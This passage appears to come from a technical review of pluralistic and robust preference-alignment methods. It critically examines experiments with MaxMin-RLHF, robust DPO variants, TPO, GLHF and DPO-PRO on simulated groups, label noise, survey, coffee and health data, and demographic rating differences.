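| Max-min, user unknown | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Matching the population | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Conditioned on the user | Always to the majority, never to the minority | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The max-min policy is not distributionally pluralistic, because it does not depend on group shares. Maximising the welfare function $0.7\log R_1+0.3\log R_2$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two groups' average rewards, does produce the matching policy, which gives A 70% of the time. This works because each group values only its own answer.

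Matching is useful when the model stands in for a population, as in piloting a survey. It is hard to defend as a way of giving advice, because it gives 30% of the majority and 70% of the minority an answer they don't want. Sorensen and colleagues add that it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless the developer limits the answers to reasonable ones.

Max-min training can encourage Overton pluralism, but only indirectly. When it gives A to half of users and B to the other half, nobody sees the full range of views. If a balanced response that sets out both views is also available and is worth $v$ to everyone, the max-min policy always gives it when $v$ is above 0.5, whereas maximising the average selects it only when $v$ is above 0.7. Worst-case training therefore favours balanced responses more than ordinary training does, but only because both groups find them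 tolerable. An evasive response worth 0.6 would beat a thorough one worth 0.55. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

An Overton response also needs a limit on which views count as reasonable, or it creates false balance between a well-supported view and a fringe one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. A max-min objective has no such limit and gives every group on the developer's list an equal claim to protection.

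Steerable pluralism fits worst-case training best, provided the policy sees the group label. Without the label, max-min training produces a policy that splits evenly between answers and can't be steered afterwards, because it has no information about which group wanted which answer. The reward models still contain that information, so they are worth keeping if a developer may later want to personalise.

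Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use a calibrated ensemble after training one policy per member. A developer can show users all the policies' responses, let each user select a policy, or choose a policy at random according to the ensemble's weights. All three preserve the differences between members. Max-min training over the same members discards the weights and trains a single policy.

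### Which groups count

Errors in grouping users carry over to the policy. If a clustering algorithm sorts people by how much they like long answers, both clusters in the 70/30 example could contain the same 70/30 split. Both reward models would then prefer A, and the max-min policy would always give it. Every cluster would appear well served, even though 30% of users would never get the answer they prefer.

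Having too few clusters causes a similar problem. Suppose 40% of people want only A, 30% want only B and 30% want only C. With three clusters, the max-min policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the algorithm merges the last two groups and fits their average reward, the policy still gives A a third of the time, but every split of the remaining two-thirds between B and C scores the same, including one that never gives C. Adding clusters avoids this but leaves less data for each, and a small cluster of careless annotators would have as much influence on the policy as a real minority.

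Hard clusters also poorly fit people who agree with different groups on different subjects. Someone may share one group's politics and another's taste in prose. PAL's weights allow for this, as does GDPO, which models beliefs separately for each question. Guarantees for overlapping groups also help, but only for memberships the developer has listed and can observe.

Researchers disagree about whether to name groups at all. Halpern and colleagues object that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Chen and colleagues object to developers choosing the dimensions of disagreement in advance. These are good reasons not to use demographic groups as a substitute for preferences. But clustering finds the people whose choices differ most in the data, and they may not be the people a developer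 has a duty to protect. Disabled people, for example, might agree with everyone else on nearly all comparisons but differ on the few that matter most to them. A clustering algorithm would probably miss this group, whereas a developer who had named it could check for those differences.

Data collection can remove disagreement between annotators before anyone chooses a method. Chen and colleagues point out that many datasets give annotators a strict rubric, and that the researchers behind a popular dataset of Reddit summaries kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough. In Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of image preferences, users agreed on 94% of the training pairs labelled by more than one user. On the Reddit summaries, PAL predicted choices about equally well with one prototype (59.3%), five (59.7%) and ten (59.5%). These similar results don't show that people agree about summaries,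 because the collection process had removed much of the disagreement.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating which kind of pluralism a system aims for and whose judgements define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. That makes the choice of whose judgements count visible but doesn't settle who should make it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists the governance of alignment objectives among the field's unsolved problems. Max-min training makes the question more pressing because including one more group can change the policy for everybody.

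### Personalisation or a shared policy

The table strongly supports personalisation. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model tied too closely to one set of values becomes less useful to people who don't share them, and that customisation within agreed limits is the natural remedy.

The advantage depends on identifying users correctly. If a policy predicts each user's group with accuracy $q$ and acts on the prediction, both groups receive an average reward of $q$. That beats the shared max-min policy when $q$ exceeds 0.5, but it beats the majority policy on average only when $q$ exceeds 0.7. With 60% accuracy, a developer who cares only about the average should always answer A, while one who cares about the minority should use the prediction.

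Personalisation also has drawbacks that the rewards in the table don't measure. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring a model to each individual may reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation, which is partly why they keep their ensembles small. Steering by broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes. Some questions have a correct answer that shouldn't depend on who asks, and some outputs, such as a public notice, have to be the same for everyone. These last cases require a shared policy, and worst-case training is one defensible way to choose it.

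A developer can also combine the two by personalising for users who state their preferences and using a shared policy for the rest. Nobody then knows the mix of preferences among those remaining users. If all 70 majority users in the example state their preference but only 10 of the 30 minority users do, the remaining 20 all want B. A shared policy trained on the original 70/30 split would always give them A, while a max-min policy would give them B half the time.

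## Experiments with constructed groups and shifts

Researchers cannot easily check whether worst-case training helps a minority of real users, because nobody knows those users' true rewards. Most therefore construct the disagreement themselves. They write down what each group prefers, have a classifier or another language model label responses accordingly, and change the groups or the preferences before testing. They can then measure how well a policy serves each group. But they also choose how much the groups conflict and how far the population shifts, and several of the results below depend heavily on those choices.

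### Majorities and minorities in MaxMin-RLHF

In the first experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews for two simulated groups. One group supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, as scored by a sentiment classifier. The other preferred shorter reviews. RLHF with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

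The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short positive review suited both groups. Pooled training neglected the minority even though serving it would have left the majority almost no worse off, which is a good reason to change the method. But any objective that gave brevity enough weight, including an equally weighted average of the two rewards, should have led to the same reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that the minimum is the right objective.

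The second experiment used the open model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following different instructions for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues built three pairs of groups. For one pair, they varied the ratio of majority to minority users and trained a single reward model on the pooled data. The last column of the table shows their results reweighted by group size.

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average, groups weighted equally | Average, weighted by group size |
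|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model ranked most of the minority's pairs wrongly. The paper's total accuracy weights the groups equally, which makes the model appear to have got worse overall. Weighted by group size, accuracy at 10:1 was about the same as at 1:1. A developer who tracked only the size-weighted average would have seen no problem, so it is worth measuring accuracy separately for each group, whatever the training method.

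Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell below gives the win rates for the two groups in a pair. At 10:1, the first group is the majority.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
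| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with the single reward at 10:1, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points with no apparent loss for the first. However, the paper describes MaxMin-RLHF's training users as evenly split between the groups, so the single reward at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points in the three pairs, so balancing the data accounts for most of the improvement in two of them.

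The win rates also come from only 50 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 7 points. All six differences from the 1:1 policy favour MaxMin-RLHF, so the benefit may well be real, but its size is very uncertain. Developers who need the method most will have unbalanced data, and the rerun by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that MaxMin-RLHF helps a small minority less in that case.

GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so the win rates measure how well the policies matched GPT-4's interpretation of each group's instructions. That interpretation may differ from what people with those preferences would want.

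### From fear to anger

Xu and colleagues tested WDPO and KLDPO on a dataset of short social-media posts labelled by emotion. They trained a classifier on the posts, used it to score GPT-2's completions for anger and fear, and simulated annotators with the reward

$$r_\alpha(y)=\alpha\,r_{\text{anger}}(y)+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{fear}}(y).$$

During training $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the annotators mostly wanted fearful text. At test time the researchers varied $\alpha$ up to 1, where only anger counts. They also ran a version that raises the two scores to the powers $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ and multiplies them.

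Plain DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences, and its reward fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose. WDPO and KLDPO had roughly constant rewards and overtook DPO as the preferences shifted. Protection against the shift therefore meant lower reward for users who resembled the original annotators.

In the additive version of the test, a fixed policy's average reward is $\alpha$ times its average anger score plus $(1-\alpha)$ times its average fear score. The curve is therefore a straight line and contains no information beyond those two averages. A flat line means only that the policy's text is about as angry as it is fearful.

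Training a policy less can also flatten its line. Suppose the reference policy averages 0.2 for both emotions and DPO moves it to 0.8 for fear and 0.1 for anger. A policy halfway between them scores 0.5 and 0.15. At $\alpha=0.1$, DPO scores 0.73 and the halfway policy 0.47. At $\alpha=1$, the halfway policy scores higher, 0.15 to 0.10, though it has no specific protection against distribution shift.

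The theory doesn't settle which explanation is right. KLDPO's ambiguity set contains reweightings of comparisons that mostly reward fear, and no theorem guarantees that the comparisons with the highest losses reward anger. A more convincing test would compare policies at the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, or include plain DPO with a stronger penalty.

Sahu and Wells ran the same benchmark with robust versions of REBEL, using 64 held-out prompts. Plain DPO and REBEL lost reward as $\alpha$ moved away from its training value. This result supports Xu and colleagues' finding about DPO and extends it to a method with a different loss. Sahu and Wells report that their robust versions outperformed the ordinary methods and the earlier robust ones on unseen mixtures of preferences. Because they used the same benchmark, their results still don't separate the effect of robustness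 from that of milder training.

Xu and colleagues next used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities such as honesty and coherence. For each of three pairs of qualities, they labelled training comparisons by the average of the two qualities and tested the policies on five scores. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores for all three pairs.

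In one of these runs, two of the five test scores measured the qualities used in training, and the robust methods did better on those too. That advantage is useful, but because it appears without any shift, it looks like better training in general. ArmoRM produced both the labels and the test scores, so the test can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit ArmoRM's mistakes. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's test of their regret method is better in this respect, because a separate reward model scored the outputs.

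### Shifts in groups, prompts and preferences

*TPO* uses the same emotion data but separates several kinds of shift, which makes its results more informative. For each prompt, the researchers scored eight completions with a mixture of 20% anger and 80% fear, and used the best and worst as a training pair. A clustering algorithm sorted the examples into six groups. They then built four tests:

- **Group shift.** The groups' shares change from 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% in training to equal shares.
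- **Prompt shift.** A synonym replaces at most one word in each prompt.
- **Preference shift.** The mixture changes to 80% anger and 20% fear.
- **Combined shift.** All three happen together.

The table shows how often each policy orders a pair correctly under group shift, on average and in the worst group, for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Figures after ± are standard deviations over three random seeds.

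| Method | Qwen 0.5B, average | Qwen 0.5B, worst group | Llama 1B, average | Llama 1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% ± 0.9 | 88.2% | 83.4% ± 1.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.7% | 77.1% ± 0.8 | 84.7% | 79.9% ± 2.3 |
| WDPO | 82.7% | 78.9% ± 0.5 | 87.2% | 80.9% ± 0.6 |
| TPO, group reweighting only | 83.0% | 76.8% ± 1.4 | 88.6% | 83.4% ± 2.1 |
| Full TPO | 84.6% | 81.7% ± 0.6 | 89.1% | 83.5% ± 1.1 |

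Group reweighting alone hardly helped the worst group, even though it is designed for this shift. It gained 0.6 points on the Qwen model, less than one standard error, and did no better than DPO on the Llama model. This version of TPO is essentially Group Robust Preference Optimization, so the result challenges the idea that reweighting by itself protects small groups.

The most likely reason is that these groups did not have conflicting preferences. The same formula labelled every cluster's comparisons, so one policy could in principle satisfy all of them. Reweighting would then help only if the policy had underfitted the small groups. Perturbing the prompts alone raised the Qwen model's worst-group accuracy to 80.4%, achieving most of full TPO's improvement. This suggests that poor generalisation to new examples from small groups was a bigger problem than those groups' weight in training.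 It fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO works much better with strong regularisation. However, the benchmark provides little evidence about groups with opposing preferences, which are the main reason for using group methods in preference learning.

The test shift was also larger than the method was set up to cover. Moving from the training shares to equal shares is a total variation distance of 0.32, but the largest group radius tried was 0.2. Full TPO still did well on the Qwen model, so the worst-case guarantee can't explain that result. The guarantee also gives no reason to expect the group component alone to be enough.

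Small differences in worst-group accuracy deserve little weight. Group shift changes the groups' shares but not the preferences within each group, so true worst-group accuracy should be the same with and without it. Yet on the Qwen model, WDPO's measured accuracy on the worst group fell from 84.1% without the shift to 78.9% with it, and its lead over DPO shrank from about 6 points to 3. The likely cause is the choice of test examples, since the smallest group makes up only 3% of the unshifted test set. Variation between training seeds doesn't measure this source of error.

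The researchers also trained 3-billion-parameter models. The next table compares TPO's lead over DPO on unshifted data with its average lead across the four shifts, in percentage points.

| Model | Average accuracy, no shift | Average accuracy, shifted | Worst group, no shift | Worst group, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.1 | +2.6 | +7.3 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
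| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.1 | +4.0 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | +5.2 | +4.5 | +4.7 |

If TPO mainly protected against shifts, its lead should be larger on shifted data. Its lead in average accuracy is larger there for both Qwen models but neither Llama model, and its lead on the worst group is clearly larger only for Qwen2.5-3B. TPO improved average accuracy for every model in every test, but on the Llama models, most of the benefit seems to come from better training overall.

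The preference shift was fairly mild. Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with plain DPO still ordered 82.9% of pairs correctly after the weights on anger and fear swapped, compared with 86.9% before. In this dataset, completions that score well on one mixture evidently tend to score well on the other. Two groups with opposite preferences would be a much harder test.

The researchers chose the radii by accuracy on unshifted validation data, which is a strength of the study because tuning on the test shifts would have given TPO information that a developer wouldn't have. But choosing by average accuracy may favour settings that do little for the worst group, which could be another reason why reweighting alone performed poorly.

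The study also tests earlier methods independently. Averaged over the four shifts, WDPO raised the Qwen model's worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points relative to DPO but lowered the Llama model's by 1.3. The earlier claim that WDPO consistently does better under shift therefore held on one of these two models.

### What a simulated radius covers

In language-model experiments, the true distribution is unknown, so nobody can check whether it lies inside the ambiguity set. Sahu and Wells therefore built a simulation with a known true distribution, 15 groups, 12 features and a log-linear policy. The ambiguity set is a chi-squared ball around the observed group shares.

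They compared two ways of shrinking the radius as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. In the first, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_n=\frac{\chi^2_{14,\,q}}{n},$$

where $\chi^2_{14,q}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with 14 degrees of freedom stays below with probability $q$. This is the standard range of sampling error for 15 group shares. The true and observed shares then lay within this distance about as often as intended, for example 90% of the time with $q=0.9$. The error in the learned parameters fell at roughly $n^{-1/4}$. In the second, the radius shrinks as $1/n^2$. The error fell closer to $n^{-1/2}$, but the ball soon stopped covering the true shares.

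The simulation confirms that a developer has to trade coverage against accuracy. Sahu and Wells attribute the slower rate to bias, because reweighting pulls the estimate away from the parameters that generated the data. The simulation therefore leaves open whether a robust estimate also converges slowly to its own worst-case optimum, the subject of the theorems discussed earlier.

Even the larger radius offers little protection against a changing population. With 16,000 comparisons and $q=0.9$, the radius is about 0.0013. In a population split 90/10, a ball of that size allows the minority's share to rise only from 10% to about 11%.

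### Flipped labels

Other experiments test robustness to label noise. The Dr. DPO experiments trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 40% of the training labels reversed at random. They measured accuracy on the original test labels and used GPT-4 to compare the model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Labels reversed | DPO accuracy | Dr. DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate |
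|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO's lead in accuracy was already 2.6 points before any noise was added, and it grew only to 3.6. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points while its accuracy fell by 7. Bad labels are unlikely to improve responses, so either the win rates are noisy or they measure something only loosely related to the preferences in the data. The developers also measured how far each policy had moved from the reference policy, which many of these experiments don't do. At 40% noise, Dr. DPO had moved slightly less than DPO (a divergence of 7.96 against 8.32), so its higher win rate did not come from moving further.

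*TPO* repeats this kind of test on the emotion data with Llama-3.2-1B, using only the method's protection against label flips. When the flips were random, the best method was rDPO, a variant of DPO that explicitly corrects for this kind of error. TPO generally beat plain DPO and was close to Dr. DPO. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low rates of corruption and TPO did best at high ones.

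Protection against noise can lower accuracy when the data has no noise. On the unflipped emotion data, Dr. DPO's average accuracy over the four shifts was 3.4 points below DPO's for Llama-3.2-1B, and its worst-group accuracy was lower by about the same amount. One would expect this from a method that gives less weight to comparisons it predicts badly.

### Tests of general ability

Robust training could also make a model less capable. Xu and colleagues and *TPO* both checked for this with the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's collection of six benchmarks, whose tests include mathematics, following precise instructions (IFEval) and reasoning about long stories (MuSR). The benchmarks have no user groups or shifts in preferences between users, so a good score shows that a method preserves ability but not that it serves a minority. The same is true of the mathematics and coding tests that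 Jin and colleagues used for DRTO.

Xu and colleagues report large gains for KLDPO. Llama-3.1-8B trained with KLDPO scored 75% on IFEval and 22% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 62% and 3% with DPO. KLDPO did worse on MuSR, scoring 36% against DPO's 44%. Most of that gap came from two of MuSR's three tasks, one about where people believe objects are and one about assigning people to teams.

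The gains probably reflect a weak baseline. After Xu and colleagues' DPO training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 8%. This suggests that DPO training had damaged the larger model. In the TPO paper, the same 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, using different prompts and a stronger penalty, scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on mathematics, close to KLDPO's results. KLDPO may be less sensitive to poor training settings, which would be valuable in practice, but tuning DPO properly seems to achieve similar results.

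A direct comparison on Llama-3.2-1B found only small differences. *TPO* reports the following scores for four methods trained on the same data:

| Method | Average over six benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.3% | 51.3% |
| WDPO | 28.0% | 47.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.0% | 52.1% |
| TPO | 28.8% | 53.0% |

WDPO scored 3.4 points below DPO on IFEval here, whereas Xu and colleagues had found it 1 to 4 points ahead on the same model. Dr. DPO had the highest average despite its poor results on the emotion data. The averages differ by less than a point, which is not a strong reason to choose or avoid any of these methods.

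## Experiments with real people's judgements

Experiments with constructed groups can't show how much real groups disagree or whether worst-case training helps them. Several studies come closer by using survey answers, film reviews, coffee ratings, records from a health programme or ratings of chatbot responses. In most, the researchers had to convert the data into comparisons because nobody had chosen between two responses. None tested a deployed assistant on its own users.

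| Data | Source of the training preferences | What the policy produces | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | Survey answers from five countries | One letter | Agreement with each country's most popular answer |
| Film reviews | Reviewers' star ratings | Reviews | Match to the distribution of stars |
| Coffee tasting | Ratings of four coffees | A choice of coffee | Other people's ratings |
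| Maternal health | GPT-4o-mini | Formulas for allocating phone calls | Formulas written by people, and GPT-4o-mini |
| Chatbot responses | Ratings from US and German participants | Text | GPT-4o-mini |

### Survey answers and film reviews

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues tested Group Robust Preference Optimization on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions that records the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used data from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model. Each prompt named a country and listed the options, and the model replied with a letter.

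The researchers built each comparison by taking a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and another, randomly chosen answer as the rejected one. This discards the margin between the two answers, so one with 40% support is preferred to one with 39% just as it is to one with 1%. The stated aim was to match each country's full distribution of opinion, but a policy can order every pair correctly while ignoring everyone who disagrees with their country's most common view.

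The researchers compared ordinary Identity Preference Optimization with its group-robust version. Of the five groups, groups 2 and 5 had the lowest accuracy before this stage of training. The robust version raised their weights and lowered those of the other three. Averaged over five random seeds, it had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between groups than the ordinary version. The paper shows these gains only in charts, without exact values.

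If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data and Egypt almost as much as Nigeria, so a shortage of data would not explain their low accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues think the base model was worse at these groups' questions from the start. Weighting groups by the inverse of their size would then have been the wrong remedy, because it would have given Japan the least weight.

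The weights moved in very small steps. With $\beta=0.01$, the loss on each comparison started at $(1/2\beta)^2=2{,}500$, and the step size was $5\times10^{-7}$. One comparison from a group with a fifth of the data multiplied that group's weight by $\exp(5\times10^{-7}\times2{,}500\times5)$, an increase of about 0.6%. Every group got similar increases at first, and rescaling cancelled the shared part, so only differences in loss changed the weights.

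Because each prompt names the country, the model can fit one group without fitting another worse, so the improvement must come from fitting the harder groups better. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the changing weights, because the experiment had no baseline with fixed group weights and the robust version used twice the learning rate of the ordinary one, after separate tuning. The test sets were also small, with about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. An accuracy of 70% on 31 questions has a standard error of about 8 points.

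This task is very different from what an assistant does. It tests whether a model can identify the most common opinion in a country, but someone in Cairo who asks about a news story may not want to hear the most common Egyptian opinion.

Yao and colleagues tested whether GDPO could match the distribution of one-to-five-star ratings in Amazon film reviews, which record how much people disagree about the same film. GDPO matched it more closely than supervised fine-tuning or DPO did, but the paper shows the size of the improvement only in a chart. As in their survey experiment, GDPO had the advantage of being trained on the distribution that the test measures, and the star ratings supplied the explicit beliefs it needs. The result shows that a model can reproduce real disagreement when the data record it this clearly, but it doesn't show that the reviews become more useful to readers.

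### Coffee ratings

The best measurement of welfare comes from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues used data from the 3,744 people who rated all four, and set aside 375 of them to help choose groups. Because these people rated every coffee, the researchers could calculate how well any policy served any group, which is impossible with ordinary comparison data.

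They rescaled the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1 and simulated one comparison per training respondent, in which the higher-rated coffee won and a coin flip settled ties. GLHF received these comparisons and a record of which of six overlapping groups each person belonged to: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with limited coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home. The policy served coffees at random, and a limit on how far the probabilities could move from equal capped each coffee's probability at about 73%.

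The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group, measured on people left out of training. The last column comes from a companion study with no human ratings, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

| Method | Uses groups | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | Yes | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | No | 1.25 | 1.35 |
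| Nash learning | No | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | No | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.08 means that the worst-off group got about 93% of the welfare of its own best lottery, compared with about 78% for a distortion of 1.28. GLHF also did slightly better than Nash learning for the whole population, with a distortion of 0.992 against 1.005. It could improve both measures because it served different coffees to different people.

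On the coffee data, Nash learning left the worst-off group worse off than no training. It raised average welfare by favouring coffees that some groups liked less. When the researchers relaxed the limit on the probabilities, Nash learning became worse for older people, women and less expert drinkers, while GLHF's worst-group distortion fell to 1.07. About four-fifths of the gap between GLHF and Nash learning is therefore harm that group-blind training caused. GLHF improved on equal probabilities by only 0.04.

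The theory gives no finite bound on distortion when choices follow ratings perfectly, as they did here. With noisier choices ($\beta=4$), the bound is about 2.07, but GLHF's measured distortion was 1.09. Real tastes in coffee were much easier to satisfy than those of the worst-case populations in the theorem. With very noisy choices ($\beta$ of 1 or less), a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than assigning equal probabilities, probably because about 3,000 noisy comparisons contain too little information.

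These results probably overstate the benefit for a typical set of groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at the reserved sample, having already explored the full dataset. In the reserved sample, the preferences of three of the five subgroups correlated negatively with those of the population. Brodkey and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups, so another method that uses group membership might perform equally well.

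The ratios also depend on treating the lowest rating as zero utility. Suppose a group's best lottery averages a rating of 3.4 and the policy's lottery averages 3.0. The rescaled utilities are 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.20, but the ratio of the original ratings is 1.13.

The companion study uses text, but its groups are artificially informative. The researchers created imaginary respondents by shuffling the ratings for each answer within a persona and combining them, so two respondents with the same persona differ only by chance. Real people of the same age and education can have lasting differences in taste. Giving all six answers equal probability also did badly, partly because two of them were factually wrong, so it was easier to improve on.

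### Allocating calls in a maternal health programme

The non-profit ARMMAN sends mothers health messages by automated phone call, and health workers can also make a limited number of live calls. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, used DPO-PRO to help decide who should get the live calls. Their simulation used real records of 2,100 mothers and allowed 210 live calls a week. A health worker would write an instruction, such as focusing on young mothers with low incomes. The language model would turn it into a formula that scores mothers by their characteristics, and a planning algorithm would use the scores to allocate the calls.

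GPT-4o-mini supplied all the preferences, because human annotation would have been expensive. It judged each of 9,500 pairs of formulas ten times, and DPO-PRO treated the share of judgements favouring each formula as an uncertain estimate. The method therefore guarded against inconsistency in GPT-4o-mini's judgements but not against disagreement between health workers or mothers.

In one of the two tests, the researchers measured each allocation with formulas that people had written for an earlier study. In the other, GPT-4o-mini compared each allocation with one based on the preferred formula in the dataset. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* reports the following results for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the original labels and with 30% of them reversed.

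| Method | Human-written formula, original labels | Human-written formula, 30% reversed | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.3$ | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.3$ scored 6% higher than DPO on the human-written formulas with the original labels, and 3% higher with the reversed labels. It came close to an earlier system in which Gemini 2.0 repeatedly revises its own formulas without training on this data. That system scored 6,073 and won 24.8% of comparisons, but it is slower to run and requires sending data to an outside company.

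Reversing labels improved every method's score on the human-written formulas. DPO gained 242 points, more than the 198 by which DPO-PRO then beat it. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's labels were already poor, and that the extra noise stopped the model from fitting their errors too closely. DPO-PRO may have helped in the same way. A comparison with DPO under a stronger penalty would show whether DPO-PRO's particular ambiguity set matters.

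An earlier workshop paper by Kim and colleagues tested the same task with Llama 3 8B and found a much larger effect. With the original labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO's win rate fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO's rose to 63.9%. Robustness should limit the damage from bad labels, but it doesn't explain why adding them raised DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 points. Phi-3-mini showed nothing similar, so the size of any benefit on this task remains uncertain.

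The researchers tested heavier noise only on UltraFeedback, a general dataset whose preferences came from a reward model. With 30% of labels reversed, DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ won 33.5% of comparisons and DPO won 36.2%. With 60% reversed, DPO-PRO won 28.0% and DPO won 27.0%.

This small lead is less encouraging than it looks. When most labels are wrong, the data on average favour the worse response. A response that 90% would prefer appears to have 42% support, and every pair has an apparent split between 40/60 and 60/40. At $\rho=0.1$, DPO-PRO treats all such splits as possible ties, so the reference policy already minimises its loss. The best result it can achieve in this setting is therefore the same as not training.

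### How much demographic groups differ

The case for protecting demographic groups depends on how much their preferences differ. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five chatbot responses each on five scales, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training, so the material was more contentious than in ordinary use.

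People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how ratings varied with each characteristic, holding the others fixed:

- Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did.
- Conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
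- People aged 51–60 rated them as 41% less helpful than people aged 18–30 did.

These percentages are most likely changes in the odds of giving a higher rating, which is what this kind of regression estimates. If so, the changes in probability are smaller. A man would have a 45% chance of rating a response above some level of toxicity if a similar woman had a 50% chance. The largest effect, 58%, would raise a 50% chance to 61%. No characteristic mattered on every scale. For example, politics, ethnicity and age had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

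Most of the disagreement remained within groups. The researchers measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 among women and the same among men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the political and ethnic groups. So a developer who knows someone's gender, politics or ethnicity still can't predict that person's ratings well. Some of this disagreement is probably due to careless rating, but Zhang and colleagues' survey of five countries also found wide variation within each one.

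Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. GPT-4o-mini gave all these scores, so they measure the differences between models against one fixed standard and don't show whether, for instance, Black participants would have preferred the model trained on their own ratings.

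The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. The table shows how much DPO reduced toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

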